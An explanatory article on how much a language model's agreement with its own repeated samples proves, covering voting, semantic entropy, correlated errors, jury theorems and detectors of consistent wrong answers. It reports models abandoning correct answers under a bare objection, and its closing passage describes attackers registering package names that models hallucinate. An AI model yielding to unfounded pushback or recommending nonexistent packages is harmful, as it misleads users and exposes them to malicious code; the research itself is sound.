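# When a language model agrees with itself and the user disagrees: correlated errors and how much self-agreement proves

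## What it means for a model to agree with itself

A large language model continues text with some randomness, so it can give different answers when asked the same question twice. Each answer is a sample. When most samples for a question agree, researchers and developers often take that as evidence that the answer is right. Some methods return the most common answer, and others flag the questions on which the answers differ. The strength of this evidence matters most when someone disputes the answer.

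Suppose a user asks a model what the cancer drug sotorasib acts on, and the model answers KRAS G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. The user replies that this is wrong but gives no reason. Before the model responds, the developer's software asks it the original question ten more times, each in a fresh conversation that doesn't include the objection. The model answers KRAS G12C all ten times.

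A model holds firm if it keeps its answer after such an objection, and yields if it gives the answer up, whether for the user's alternative or for something else. Models differ a great deal in how they respond. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested this with the bare objection "You are wrong!" Correct answers fell from 169 to 166 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 133 to 114 for GPT-5.2, and from 131 to 49 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave up 93 correct answers and fixed 11 wrong ones. To improve on this, a developer needs evidence about which answers the model should defend, and one easy check is to sample the model ten times and see whether the answers match.

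The ten matching samples don't show whether the sotorasib answer is right. It is right, but a model that had learned the wrong variant, KRAS G12D, just as firmly would also have produced ten matching samples.

### Where the ten answers come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The probability of the whole string is the product of its token probabilities. Many strings can express the same answer, such as "KRAS G12C" and "It targets the G12C mutant of KRAS", so the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. These sums, one for each meaning, make up the model's answer distribution for the question.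 There are too many strings to list, so people estimate the distribution by sampling from it.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model picks each token. The software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them. As T approaches 0, the most probable token's probability approaches one, and the output becomes the greedy answer, which is the same on every run.

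Temperature has a large effect on agreement. Suppose the sotorasib answer depends on a single token, with probability 0.6 on C and 0.4 on D. At T = 0.5 the probability of C rises to 0.69, and at T = 0.1 to 0.98. Ten samples would all be C about 0.6% of the time at T = 1, but 84% of the time at T = 0.1. The model is the same in both cases, so "ten out of ten" means little unless one knows the temperature. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) reports that lowering the temperature on a trivia benchmark made answers more accurate but less varied, and that the spread of answers predicted error best at an intermediate temperature of 0.5.

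If a model gives an answer with probability 0.9, ten samples will all match that answer 35 percent of the time. Ten matching samples therefore cannot distinguish a model that always gives that answer from one that gives a different answer a tenth of the time. They do make an even split very unlikely, since a model that gave the answer only half the time would produce ten matches about once in a thousand tries. The samples directly show only that, for this question and at this temperature, the model gives one answer most of the time. Concluding that the answer is right requires a further assumption.

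### Self-consistency: taking a vote

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) turned repeated sampling into a method called self-consistency. The user prompts the model with a few worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The software then draws many samples (40 in the paper's main experiments, at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7), discards the reasoning and returns the most common final answer.

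In one problem, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B, a Google model, answered 40. One sampled chain of reasoning computed 60 − 20 − 15, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both reached the correct answer, 25. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, taking the most common answer among sampled chains raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5 to 74.4 percent.

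Wang and colleagues supposed that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones do. If so, a vote among sampled answers can succeed even when the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30 percent of the time. Out of 40 samples, 12 are right, and the result of the vote depends on how the 28 wrong answers are spread. If they are spread evenly over seven different numbers, each gets four votes and the right answer wins easily. If 20 of them are the same number, the right answer loses 20 to 12. Drawing more samples then makes the loss more certain, which is the failure that gives *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) its title.

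In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues noticed that accuracy rose with the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer, and they proposed using that share, the model's self-agreement, to estimate its uncertainty. Self-agreement can be useful even when voting doesn't change the answer, which is now often the case. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that the gains from voting on newer models levelled off after a few samples and sometimes reversed, because those models reliably solve in one pass many problems that used to split their samples. If nearly every question gets a unanimous answer, unanimity does little to show whether a disputed answer is right.

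### Semantic entropy: counting meanings

A vote needs answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or option letters. For answers in sentences, Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, a three-step method that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten, at temperature 1.
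2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together when each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" alone entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris", and the reverse holds too. A separate language model judges entailment in both directions, and the software merges the pair only if both judgments are positive.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each group. Entropy is zero when one group holds everything and grows as the answers spread.

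The grouping matters because ordinary entropy includes uncertainty about wording as well as about the answer. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy is 0.94 over the three strings and 0.33 after the two Paris strings are merged.

Many commercial models hide their token probabilities. For those, Farquhar and colleagues use a discrete version in which p is a group's share of the samples, and they found that it performs about as well. If all ten samples of the sotorasib answer are G12C, p is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the entropy is 0. If six are G12C and four are G12D, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.67. In bits, which use logarithms to base 2, the same split gives 0.97.

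| Split of ten samples | Self-agreement | Semantic entropy | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 90% | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 6–4 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 6–1–1–1–1 | 60% | 1.23 | 1.77 |

The last two rows show that entropy, unlike self-agreement, depends on whether the dissenting samples agree with one another. But any mistake in grouping the samples carries over into the entropy. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The software put them in different groups, which made a correct answer look doubtful.

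Researchers grade such a score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has 0.5. Suppose two right answers have splits of 10–0 and 6–4, and two wrong ones have 9–1 and 6–1–1–1–1. The right answer has lower entropy in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, all except 6–4 against 9–1, so the AUROC is 0.75.

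Farquhar and colleagues reported an average of 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings. The models they tested (Llama 2, Falcon, and an early Mistral) are now outdated, but the method is still in use. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of false model output, includes it with the same grouping rule and entropy computation.

### Why right answers often recur

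Voting and semantic entropy both rely on the assumption that right answers recur across samples while wrong ones vary. Kuhn and colleagues found this pattern in their data. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ten samples from a 30-billion-parameter model contained an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The gap was smaller on CoQA, where the model had a passage to read from, with averages of 1.27 and 1.77.

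Wrong answers in arithmetic can vary between samples because a calculation can go wrong in many places and end on many numbers. With facts, much of the variation comes from guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and grading reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. A model with no information about a person's birthday will still give a date, and a guess among equally plausible dates varies from one sample to the next.

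Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer a deeper explanation, based on calibration, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They call a model calibrated if, among the questions on which 70 percent of its samples share the top answer, that answer is right 70 percent of the time. Training on text prediction penalizes a model for putting too little probability on what the text contains. If a model put 70 percent on its top answers but they were right only 60 percent of the time, shifting some probability away from them would lower the penalty. Training should already have made such an easy improvement. The argument holds only if the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it writes the first word. Over more than 650 evaluations, with 50 samples per question, nearly all the base models (those trained only on text prediction) were well calibrated when they answered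 directly, even the small ones.

Users who disagree with a model are rarely dealing with a base model. They are usually dealing with an assistant that developers have trained further, often by rewarding the answers that human raters or automatic checkers prefer, and the argument no longer applies after that training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and the one tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated, while the version tuned on preferences between answers was markedly worse. The assistants they tested were usually overconfident, meaning that they agreed with themselves more often than they were right. Writing out a chain of reasoning also worsened calibration, but sometimes by making models underconfident. When base models reasoned through grade-school problems, their most common answer was nearly always right but had only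 a weak plurality.

More recent evidence suggests that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers less scattered. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested each of two Qwen3 models with its reasoning stage on and off, keeping the trained weights the same, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. (If the wrong answers are A, A, A and B, three of the six pairs match, so the chance is 0.5.) Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, for instance from 0.379 to 0.509 for the smaller model on a set of competition mathematics problems. Several of the individual differences are within noise, so the case rests on all ten pointing the same way. Reasoning also made errors rarer. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 0.369 to 0.136. The models were small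 by current standards, at 8 and 32 billion parameters, and it is unclear how far the effect carries over to the largest models.

### Errors the method is not meant to catch

Farquhar and colleagues built semantic entropy to detect one class of error, which they call confabulation. A confabulated answer is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change it. In their sotorasib example, a model given identical instructions answered G12C on some runs and G12D on others.

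They set aside answers that are consistently wrong because of errors in the training data, such as common misconceptions. They also exclude systematic failures of reasoning or generalization, and cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. They write that the method does not guarantee factuality. Their tests still counted every wrong answer, whatever its cause, so they regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also inferred that confabulation was a principal kind of error in the models of the day, because a classifier trained on the model's internal activations, which can also detect other kinds of error, scored only 0.687. That inference is reasonable for the models they tested, but it does not show what share of a 2026 model's remaining errors are arbitrary.

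*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that every sample repeats. Because the samples all agree, the error's semantic entropy is zero, the same as for a right answer with ten matching samples. Measurements confirm that semantic entropy fails to detect these errors.

### What ten out of ten is worth

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that a model's ten samples are unanimous on 80 percent of the questions it gets right and 40 percent of those it gets wrong. Unanimity then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the odds that the answer was right were even before sampling, unanimity raises them to two to one, or a probability of about 67 percent. If the samples were also unanimous on 80 percent of the questions the model gets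 wrong, the ratio would be 1 and unanimity would leave the odds unchanged.

Self-agreement can have a respectable AUROC even when the likelihood ratio for unanimity is weak. If all ten samples agree for 80 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, unanimity only doubles the odds that an answer is right. But if the samples split mildly on the remaining right answers and scatter widely on the remaining wrong ones, the AUROC is still 0.76, not far below the published average. Most of that score comes from the scattered errors, which don't help in judging an answer once all ten samples agree on it.

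Models adopt a user's suggestion less often when their own answers agree. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B switched to a user's suggestion on economics questions about 10 percent of the time when its first answer had zero entropy, and nearly always as entropy approached 2 bits, equivalent to an even spread over four answers. Qwen 2.5 32B's rate started at about 25 percent and rose in the same way. Keeping an answer when the samples agree is sensible to the extent that wrong answers are rarely unanimous, and measuring how often they are requires questions whose answers have been checked.

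## Why many samples from one model are worth few independent opinions

Ten samples of the sotorasib answer are independent draws in a strict sense. The software runs each one in a fresh conversation, so no sample can influence another. If the model answers G12C with probability 0.9, that is also the probability that the eleventh sample will be G12C, whatever the first ten were. But ten matching samples are weaker evidence than ten matching accounts from independent witnesses, because the samples all come from one model and can share its errors.

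Samples from one model are independent only given the model and the question, which together fix the answer distribution. Someone checking the answer doesn't know that distribution, so each sample is evidence about what the next one will be. Suppose a model answers questions with two options. On 80 percent of the questions, it picks the right option in 95 of every 100 samples, and on the other 20 percent it picks the wrong option in 95 of every 100. Across all the questions, 23 percent of samples are wrong. If one sample is wrong, however, the question probably belongs to the 20 percent the model usually gets wrong, and a second sample on it will be wrong 79 percent of the time. If the samples were independent given only the truth, that figure would still be 23 percent.

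The samples depend on one another because they all reflect the same hidden tendency of the model to answer this question in a particular way. Drawing more samples measures that tendency more precisely, but doesn't show whether the model's favoured answer is true.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured both kinds of dependence by reanalysing a public log of a small model's answers to 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500). The model had answered each problem 256 times in each of five separate sessions. For a fixed problem, the samples were practically independent. The success rate varied between sessions hardly more than chance would produce, and the correlation between samples was about 0.0007. Over all the problems together, two samples of the same problem were strongly correlated, at 0.40.

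### Jurors who hear the same evidence

The classic argument for trusting a majority vote is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each juror votes for the truth with the same probability, above one half, and the votes are independent given the truth. Then the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. If each juror is right 70 percent of the time, a jury of three is right 78 percent of the time, a jury of eleven 92 percent, and a jury of 101 almost always. If each juror is right less than half the time, a large jury is almost always wrong.

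Real jurors influence one another and share habits of thought, so their votes are correlated. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the theorem still holds if the average correlation is low enough, with a large jury's chance of being right approaching certainty. Kaniovski (2008) found that positive correlation lowers this chance, and that adding jurors can lower it further until the jury passes a certain size. In these models, a large enough jury can still overcome moderate correlation.

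Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, described a kind of dependence that adding more jurors can't overcome. Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Competent jurors who hear about the hair draw the wrong conclusion from it, and any jurors added would hear the same evidence.

Dietrich and List's model has two steps. The truth shapes the evidence, which usually points the right way but sometimes misleads. Each juror then has a better than even chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would. The votes are independent given the evidence, but not given the truth. Dietrich and List illustrate this with an outsider who knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors have voted to acquit. The outsider will infer that the evidence is badly misleading and expect the eleventh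 juror to acquit too. If the votes were independent given the truth, as Condorcet assumed, the first ten would not help the outsider predict the eleventh.

As the jury grows, its majority verdict becomes more likely to match the ideal reading of the evidence, so the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. There is also a limit to what a unanimous verdict can prove. Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the evidence points the right way 90 percent of the time, and each juror matches the ideal reading 80 percent of the time. Their formula then gives the probabilities of guilt in the last column below. The middle column gives the probabilities under Condorcet's model, with jurors who are right 80 percent of the time.

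| Jurors, all voting guilty | Independent given the truth | Same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 74% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 88.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 90.0% |

Three jurors come close to the limit, and the next seven add about one percentage point. Dietrich and List point out that if the court convicts only when the probability of guilt is above 95 percent, even a unanimous jury of ten million isn't enough.

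A language model's samples are like these jurors, and what the model has learned is like the evidence. But the comparison overstates the model's reliability in one respect. Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence correctly, so a large jury goes wrong only when the evidence is misleading. A model's most common answer can be wrong even when most of its training text was right, because the model may not have learned the fact properly. Drawing more samples corrects neither this mistake nor one caused by misleading evidence.

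### The effective number of votes

Survey statisticians face a similar problem. Ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten people from ten households, because people who live together tend to be alike. Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling gives a correction for this, which Bay and Yearick apply to repeated samples from a model.

If each sample scores 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and is right with probability s, then one score has variance s(1 − s). The share of right answers among n independent samples has variance s(1 − s)/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

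Now suppose that two samples of the same question have an error correlation of ρ, meaning that they tend to be wrong on the same questions. At ρ = 0 they are independent, and at ρ = 1 they are always right or wrong together. Each of the n samples still contributes a variance of s(1 − s), but each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs now adds a covariance of ρs(1 − s). The number of right answers therefore has variance

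ns(1 − s) + n(n − 1)ρs(1 − s) = ns(1 − s)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of right answers, s(1 − s)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. A set of m independent samples would have variance s(1 − s)/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This m is the effective number of votes. It equals n when ρ is 0, and 1 when ρ is 1. In between, it rises with n toward 1/ρ but never passes it, because for large n the denominator is close to nρ. At ρ = 0.1 the limit is ten. By Bay and Yearick's calculation, the tenth sample adds about a quarter of an independent vote, and the hundredth adds less than a hundredth of one.

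When the samples are independent given the question, all of the correlation comes from differences between questions. If θ is the chance that a sample is right on a particular question, ρ is the variance of θ across questions divided by s(1 − s). In the two-option example, θ is 0.95 on 80 percent of the questions and 0.05 on the rest, so its variance is 0.130. Since s is 0.77, s(1 − s) is 0.177 and ρ is 0.73. Ten samples are worth 1.32 independent ones, and no number of samples is worth more than 1.37.

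Measured values are often about this low. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters judge whether a response to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. Each model rated each item ten times at a temperature of 0.7, under three different prompts. They computed the correlation between ratings separately for right and wrong responses, so it measures dependence given the truth. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Larger models didn't clearly have lower correlations. With the benchmark's own prompt, a model of 1 billion parameters had the highest correlation and one of 26 billion had the second highest.

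In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much the same when a model answers questions instead of judging responses. They drew 32 samples per problem from Qwen2.5-7B, an older 7-billion-parameter model, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. The error correlation was 0.59, so the 32 samples were worth 1.67 independent ones. About 79 percent of single samples were right, and the majority of the 32 was right on 81.9 percent of problems. If the samples had been independent given the truth, the majority would have been right on practically every problem.

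Correlation can also make majority voting more accurate than Condorcet's theorem predicts when a model is right less than half the time. Mistral-7B gave the right answer in about 43 percent of its samples. If the samples had been independent, the majority would have been right on only 20.6 percent of the problems, but the actual figure was 42.4 percent. Yu and colleagues used a formula that lets the chance of success vary from problem to problem. They fitted it on four samples per problem for half of the problems and predicted the accuracy of the 32-sample vote on the other half to within 5 percentage points for all three models they tested, while the independence formula missed by 18 to 24 points.

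Assuming independence can also hide errors. Statisticians can estimate how often raters are wrong without an answer key, using the pattern of agreement among several ratings of each item. The standard method assumes that the ratings are independent given the truth. When the ratings come from one model that mostly repeats itself, they rarely disagree, so the method's estimates of the error rates are far too low. Zhang and Martinez compared these estimates with human labels and found that the method underestimated the total error (the rate of accepting wrong responses plus the rate of rejecting right ones) in all 42 settings they tried. The median shortfall was 0.31, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

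### Where a long vote ends up

An effective number of 1.67 describes how precisely the 32 samples measure a model's accuracy. A vote among them has to pick an answer, and Bay and Yearick show that the two tasks have different limits. The number therefore doesn't mean that the vote is about as good as the opinion of one or two independent voters.

Ten thousand samples of one grade-school math problem will measure a model's success rate on that problem very precisely, but the problem may be unusually easy or hard. In logs of two Llama 3 models on GSM8K, Bay and Yearick found correlations of 0.47 and 0.41 between samples of the same problem. For estimating accuracy over the whole benchmark, ten thousand samples of a problem were therefore worth only 2.1 and 2.5 independent ones, so a better estimate requires testing more problems.

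As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability under the model, so the most probable answer wins. Over a set of questions, the accuracy of voting therefore converges to the share of questions whose most probable answer is correct. On the other questions, voting lowers accuracy. If the model picks the right one of two options 40 percent of the time, a majority vote among 11 samples is right 25 percent of the time, and a vote among 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

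Error correlation doesn't determine this limit. If the model in the earlier example, which is right in 30 percent of its samples, had that rate on every question, ρ would be zero and the effective number of votes would grow without bound as samples were added. But a vote over many samples could be right on every question or on none, depending on how the wrong samples were spread across different answers.

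On MATH-500, about 27 percent of single samples were correct. Voting over about 64 samples raised accuracy to 45 percent, and increasing to 256 samples changed little. But for 88 percent of the problems, at least one of the 256 samples was correct. So for 43 percent of the problems, the model produced the right answer but voting selected a wrong one. A checker that could recognize a right answer would have nearly doubled the score.

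Voting was still useful. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20 percent of the problems. On another 25 percent, the correct answer won the vote without a majority because the wrong samples were split among different answers. Wang and colleagues had hoped for this pattern when they proposed self-consistency.

The model in this log, Llama-3.2-1B, has one billion parameters and dates from 2024, and current models do far better on such problems. The limit applies to any model, but the size of the gap varies. It was already smaller for the two Llama 3 models on GSM8K, where the vote levelled off at 87 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model and 97 percent for the 70-billion-parameter one, although both produced a correct answer at least once for practically every problem. (With ten thousand tries at a whole number, some of those correct answers may be luck.) The vote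 fails on fewer questions with a stronger model, but on those questions more samples are no more help than before.

### A thousand questions with known answers

Neither limit gives the odds that a particular disputed answer is right. For that, a developer needs to know how often the samples agree when the model is right and how often they agree when it is wrong.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 two-option questions with known answers and samples ten answers to each. The most common answer is right on 800 questions. All ten answers agree on 85 percent of those 800, and on 30 percent of the 200 where the most common answer is wrong.

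| Most common answer | All ten agree | Samples split | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Wrong | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

Before the developer looks at agreement, the odds that an answer is right are 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. Unanimity has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.30, or about 2.8, which raises the odds to 680 to 60, or about 11 to 1. A unanimous answer therefore has a 92 percent chance of being right, and about one in twelve is wrong.

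Treating the samples as independent given the truth would give a very different result. The two options start out equally likely, and each sample is right about 80 percent of the time, so it favours its option by 4 to 1. Ten matching samples would then give odds of 4¹⁰ to 1, or 1,048,576 to 1. If the samples were independent, unanimous wrong answers would turn up about once in ten million questions, but the developer found 60 in a thousand.

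The multiplication goes wrong because it counts the model's tendency on the question ten times. A developer could notice the problem even without an answer key. Independent samples that were each right 80 percent of the time would be unanimous on about 107 of the 1,000 questions, but these samples were unanimous on 740.

In this example, a split among the ten samples is stronger evidence that the answer is wrong than unanimity is that it is right. The samples split on 15 percent of the questions the model gets right and 70 percent of those it gets wrong, so a split divides the odds that the answer is right by 4.7. That leaves them at 120 to 140, slightly worse than even.

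Drawing more than ten samples raises the ratio for unanimity only if the extra samples break unanimity more often when the shared answer is wrong than when it is right. If the model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.999, a hundred samples will all give that answer 90 percent of the time.

The result depends heavily on the 30 percent figure. If the samples were unanimous on only 10 percent of the wrong answers, the ratio would be 8.5 and the odds 34 to 1. If they were unanimous on 60 percent, the ratio would be 1.4 and the odds less than 6 to 1. In the original example, the odds are 11 to 1 against a user who objects to a unanimous answer, and whether the objection should prevail depends on how often such users are right.

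### When a further agreement counts

The same reasoning applies to any further check. Suppose that, after ten matching samples, an eleventh will match 99 percent of the time if the answer is right and 97 percent of the time if it is wrong. That match has a likelihood ratio of 1.02 and raises the odds in the example from 11.3 to 11.6.

In 2018 the philosopher Jonah Schupbach proposed a general test of this kind for robustness, the support that a scientific result gains when different methods all arrive at it. On his account, the value of a new method depends on whether it can rule out a rival explanation of the agreement so far. It can do so when it would probably agree with the earlier methods if the hypothesis were true and disagree if the rival were true.

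When ten samples match, the model may have firmly learned a wrong answer. Further agreement is evidence against that explanation only if it might not have occurred had the first answer been wrong. An eleventh sample adds little such evidence, because a model that had firmly learned G12D would almost certainly give G12D again. The sample is like one more juror in the same courtroom, whom Dietrich and List contrast with a juror who has viewed the crime scene from another angle and brings a separate item of evidence.

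A check on a model's self-agreement is useful only if it could avoid the model's original mistake. Rewording the question helps only if the mistake depends on the old wording. Asking another company's model helps to the extent that it might have answered correctly where the first model was wrong. If both had learned G12D from the same faulty web page, the second model's agreement would add no evidence.

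## Wrong answers that come back in every sample

The example with 1,000 questions assumed that 30 percent of a model's wrong answers come back in every sample. Tan and colleagues looked for such errors in real models and tested whether existing detectors could find them.

They compared each model's greedy answer to a question with a reference answer. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5 and used the same entailment rule as semantic entropy to check whether all 16 answers meant the same thing. If all 16 matched, the greedy answer was a self-consistent error. If even one sample differed, it was what they call an inconsistent error, or a scattered one.

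The low temperature makes an error more likely to be labeled self-consistent. If a model choosing between two answers gives the wrong one with probability 0.9 at a temperature of 1, all 15 samples will be wrong 21 percent of the time at that temperature, but 83 percent of the time at 0.5. So for some self-consistent errors, the model would sometimes answer differently at a higher temperature.

### Larger models, fewer scattered errors

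Tan and colleagues tested nine chat models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on science questions from SciQ. Larger models made far fewer scattered errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly with model size.

Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the errors that remain. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, a small model gets 460 wrong and a large one gets 160 wrong, and that each is unanimous on 60 of the questions it gets wrong. If both are unanimous on 80 percent of the questions they get right, the likelihood ratio for unanimity is 6.1 for the small model and 2.1 for the large one, so unanimity is weaker evidence that the large model is right. The large model's unanimous answers are still more likely to be right, with odds of about 11 to 1 compared with 7 to 1 for the small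 model, because it is right more often to begin with.

Faulty reference answers could partly explain why self-consistent errors don't become rarer as models improve. If a reference answer is wrong and a model gives the right answer in every sample, the grader will count a self-consistent error. Better models wouldn't produce fewer of these cases. Tan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B as the grader, reviewed 300 of its gradings by hand, and disagreed with one. But the grader's task was to compare answers with the references, so their review is weak evidence that the references were right.

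These models are from 2024, and newer ones get fewer trivia questions wrong. To measure how often the newer models give the same wrong answer in every sample, researchers need harder questions, such as the graduate-level science questions in the GPQA benchmark.

### What the detectors missed

Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of detector. Token probability is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. Self-evaluation prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true or false and records the probability of "true". They computed semantic entropy from ten samples at a temperature of 0.5. The fourth detector was a probe, a small neural network that learns to separate right answers from wrong ones using the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text.

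For each model and dataset, they built one set in which all the wrong answers were self-consistent errors and another in which all were scattered. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones, so the probes had equal amounts of training data. These are the AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, where 0.5 is chance:

| Detector | Scattered errors | Self-consistent errors |
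|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy fails to detect self-consistent errors largely because of how those errors are defined. A model that has just given the same wrong answer 15 times will nearly always give it ten more times, so the entropy of a self-consistent error is zero or close to it. A right answer's entropy can equal zero but can't be lower. If every wrong answer has zero entropy and ties count half, the AUROC is half the share of right answers that are unanimous, so it can't exceed 0.5. A score of 0.46 would then mean that 92 percent of the right answers were unanimous too. Across the four models and two datasets, the scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Two were slightly above 0.5, so the wrong answers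 can't all have had an estimated entropy of exactly zero.

The other detectors' drops in performance are more informative, because they don't follow automatically from the definition of a self-consistent error. Token probability is an intermediate case, since an answer that a model always gives will tend to have probable tokens. But self-evaluation involves asking the model a new question, and the probe doesn't use the samples. Both still did worse on self-consistent errors for every model and dataset.

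A likely reason is that these detectors partly measure how stable the model's answer is, and a self-consistent error is as stable as most right answers. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) studied how answers change with the prompt and similarly concluded that detection techniques pick up consistency and not correctness.

That conclusion is a little too strong for the probes, which still scored 0.79, well above chance. The hidden states contain some information about the error even when all the samples agree. Using it requires access to those states, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't give, and answers already marked right or wrong. The lower score of the probe trained on TriviaQA suggests that the marked answers should also come from the same subject as the questions being checked.

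Published averages can hide this, because the score on a mixed set of errors is a weighted average of the two columns in the table. Semantic entropy scores 0.80 if a fifth of the errors are self-consistent and 0.67 if half are. A detector tested on an older model with many scattered errors may therefore look better than it would on a newer one.

### Checking the answer with a second model

Another model often doesn't make the same error. On the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6 percent of the time. The comparison covers one pair of models, and Llama is five times larger, so it can probably answer many of the questions that Qwen can't. The figure also excludes questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer in only some of its samples.

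Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a better detector, without asking the second model for an answer of its own. They gave it the question together with the first model's answer, recorded its hidden states and trained a probe on them. The combined score is

(1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (second model's probe),

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen for its performance on separate validation questions. The method needs one pass through the second model and no extra samples.

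With Qwen2.5-14B as the second model, the score on Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors in SciQ rose from 0.79 to 0.87. The score of the probe trained on TriviaQA rose from 0.73 to 0.83. When the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, adding a second model raised the score by 0.01 to 0.08 in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

The improvement could arise because the second model knows more or because it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues tried four second models on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ, where the first model's own probe scored 0.825.

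| Second model | Its probe alone | Both probes | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

Both small models did slightly worse alone than the first model's probe, yet combining either one with that probe improved the results, so their hidden states must have held something that the first model's lacked. The large models' gains probably came mostly from their greater knowledge. For Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight was 1, which leaves out the first model's probe entirely. At each size, the model from the other family did better by about 0.01, but this is a small difference on a single dataset.

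### Software packages that don't exist

Programmers install much of their reusable code as packages, by name, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If a model repeatedly recommends the same nonexistent package, an attacker can register its name, upload malicious code and wait for people to install it.

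Simon Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an early demonstration by Bar Lanyado, who noticed that models repeatedly recommended a nonexistent package called "huggingface-cli". He published a harmless package under that name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months, though the count doesn't show how many came from following a model's advice.

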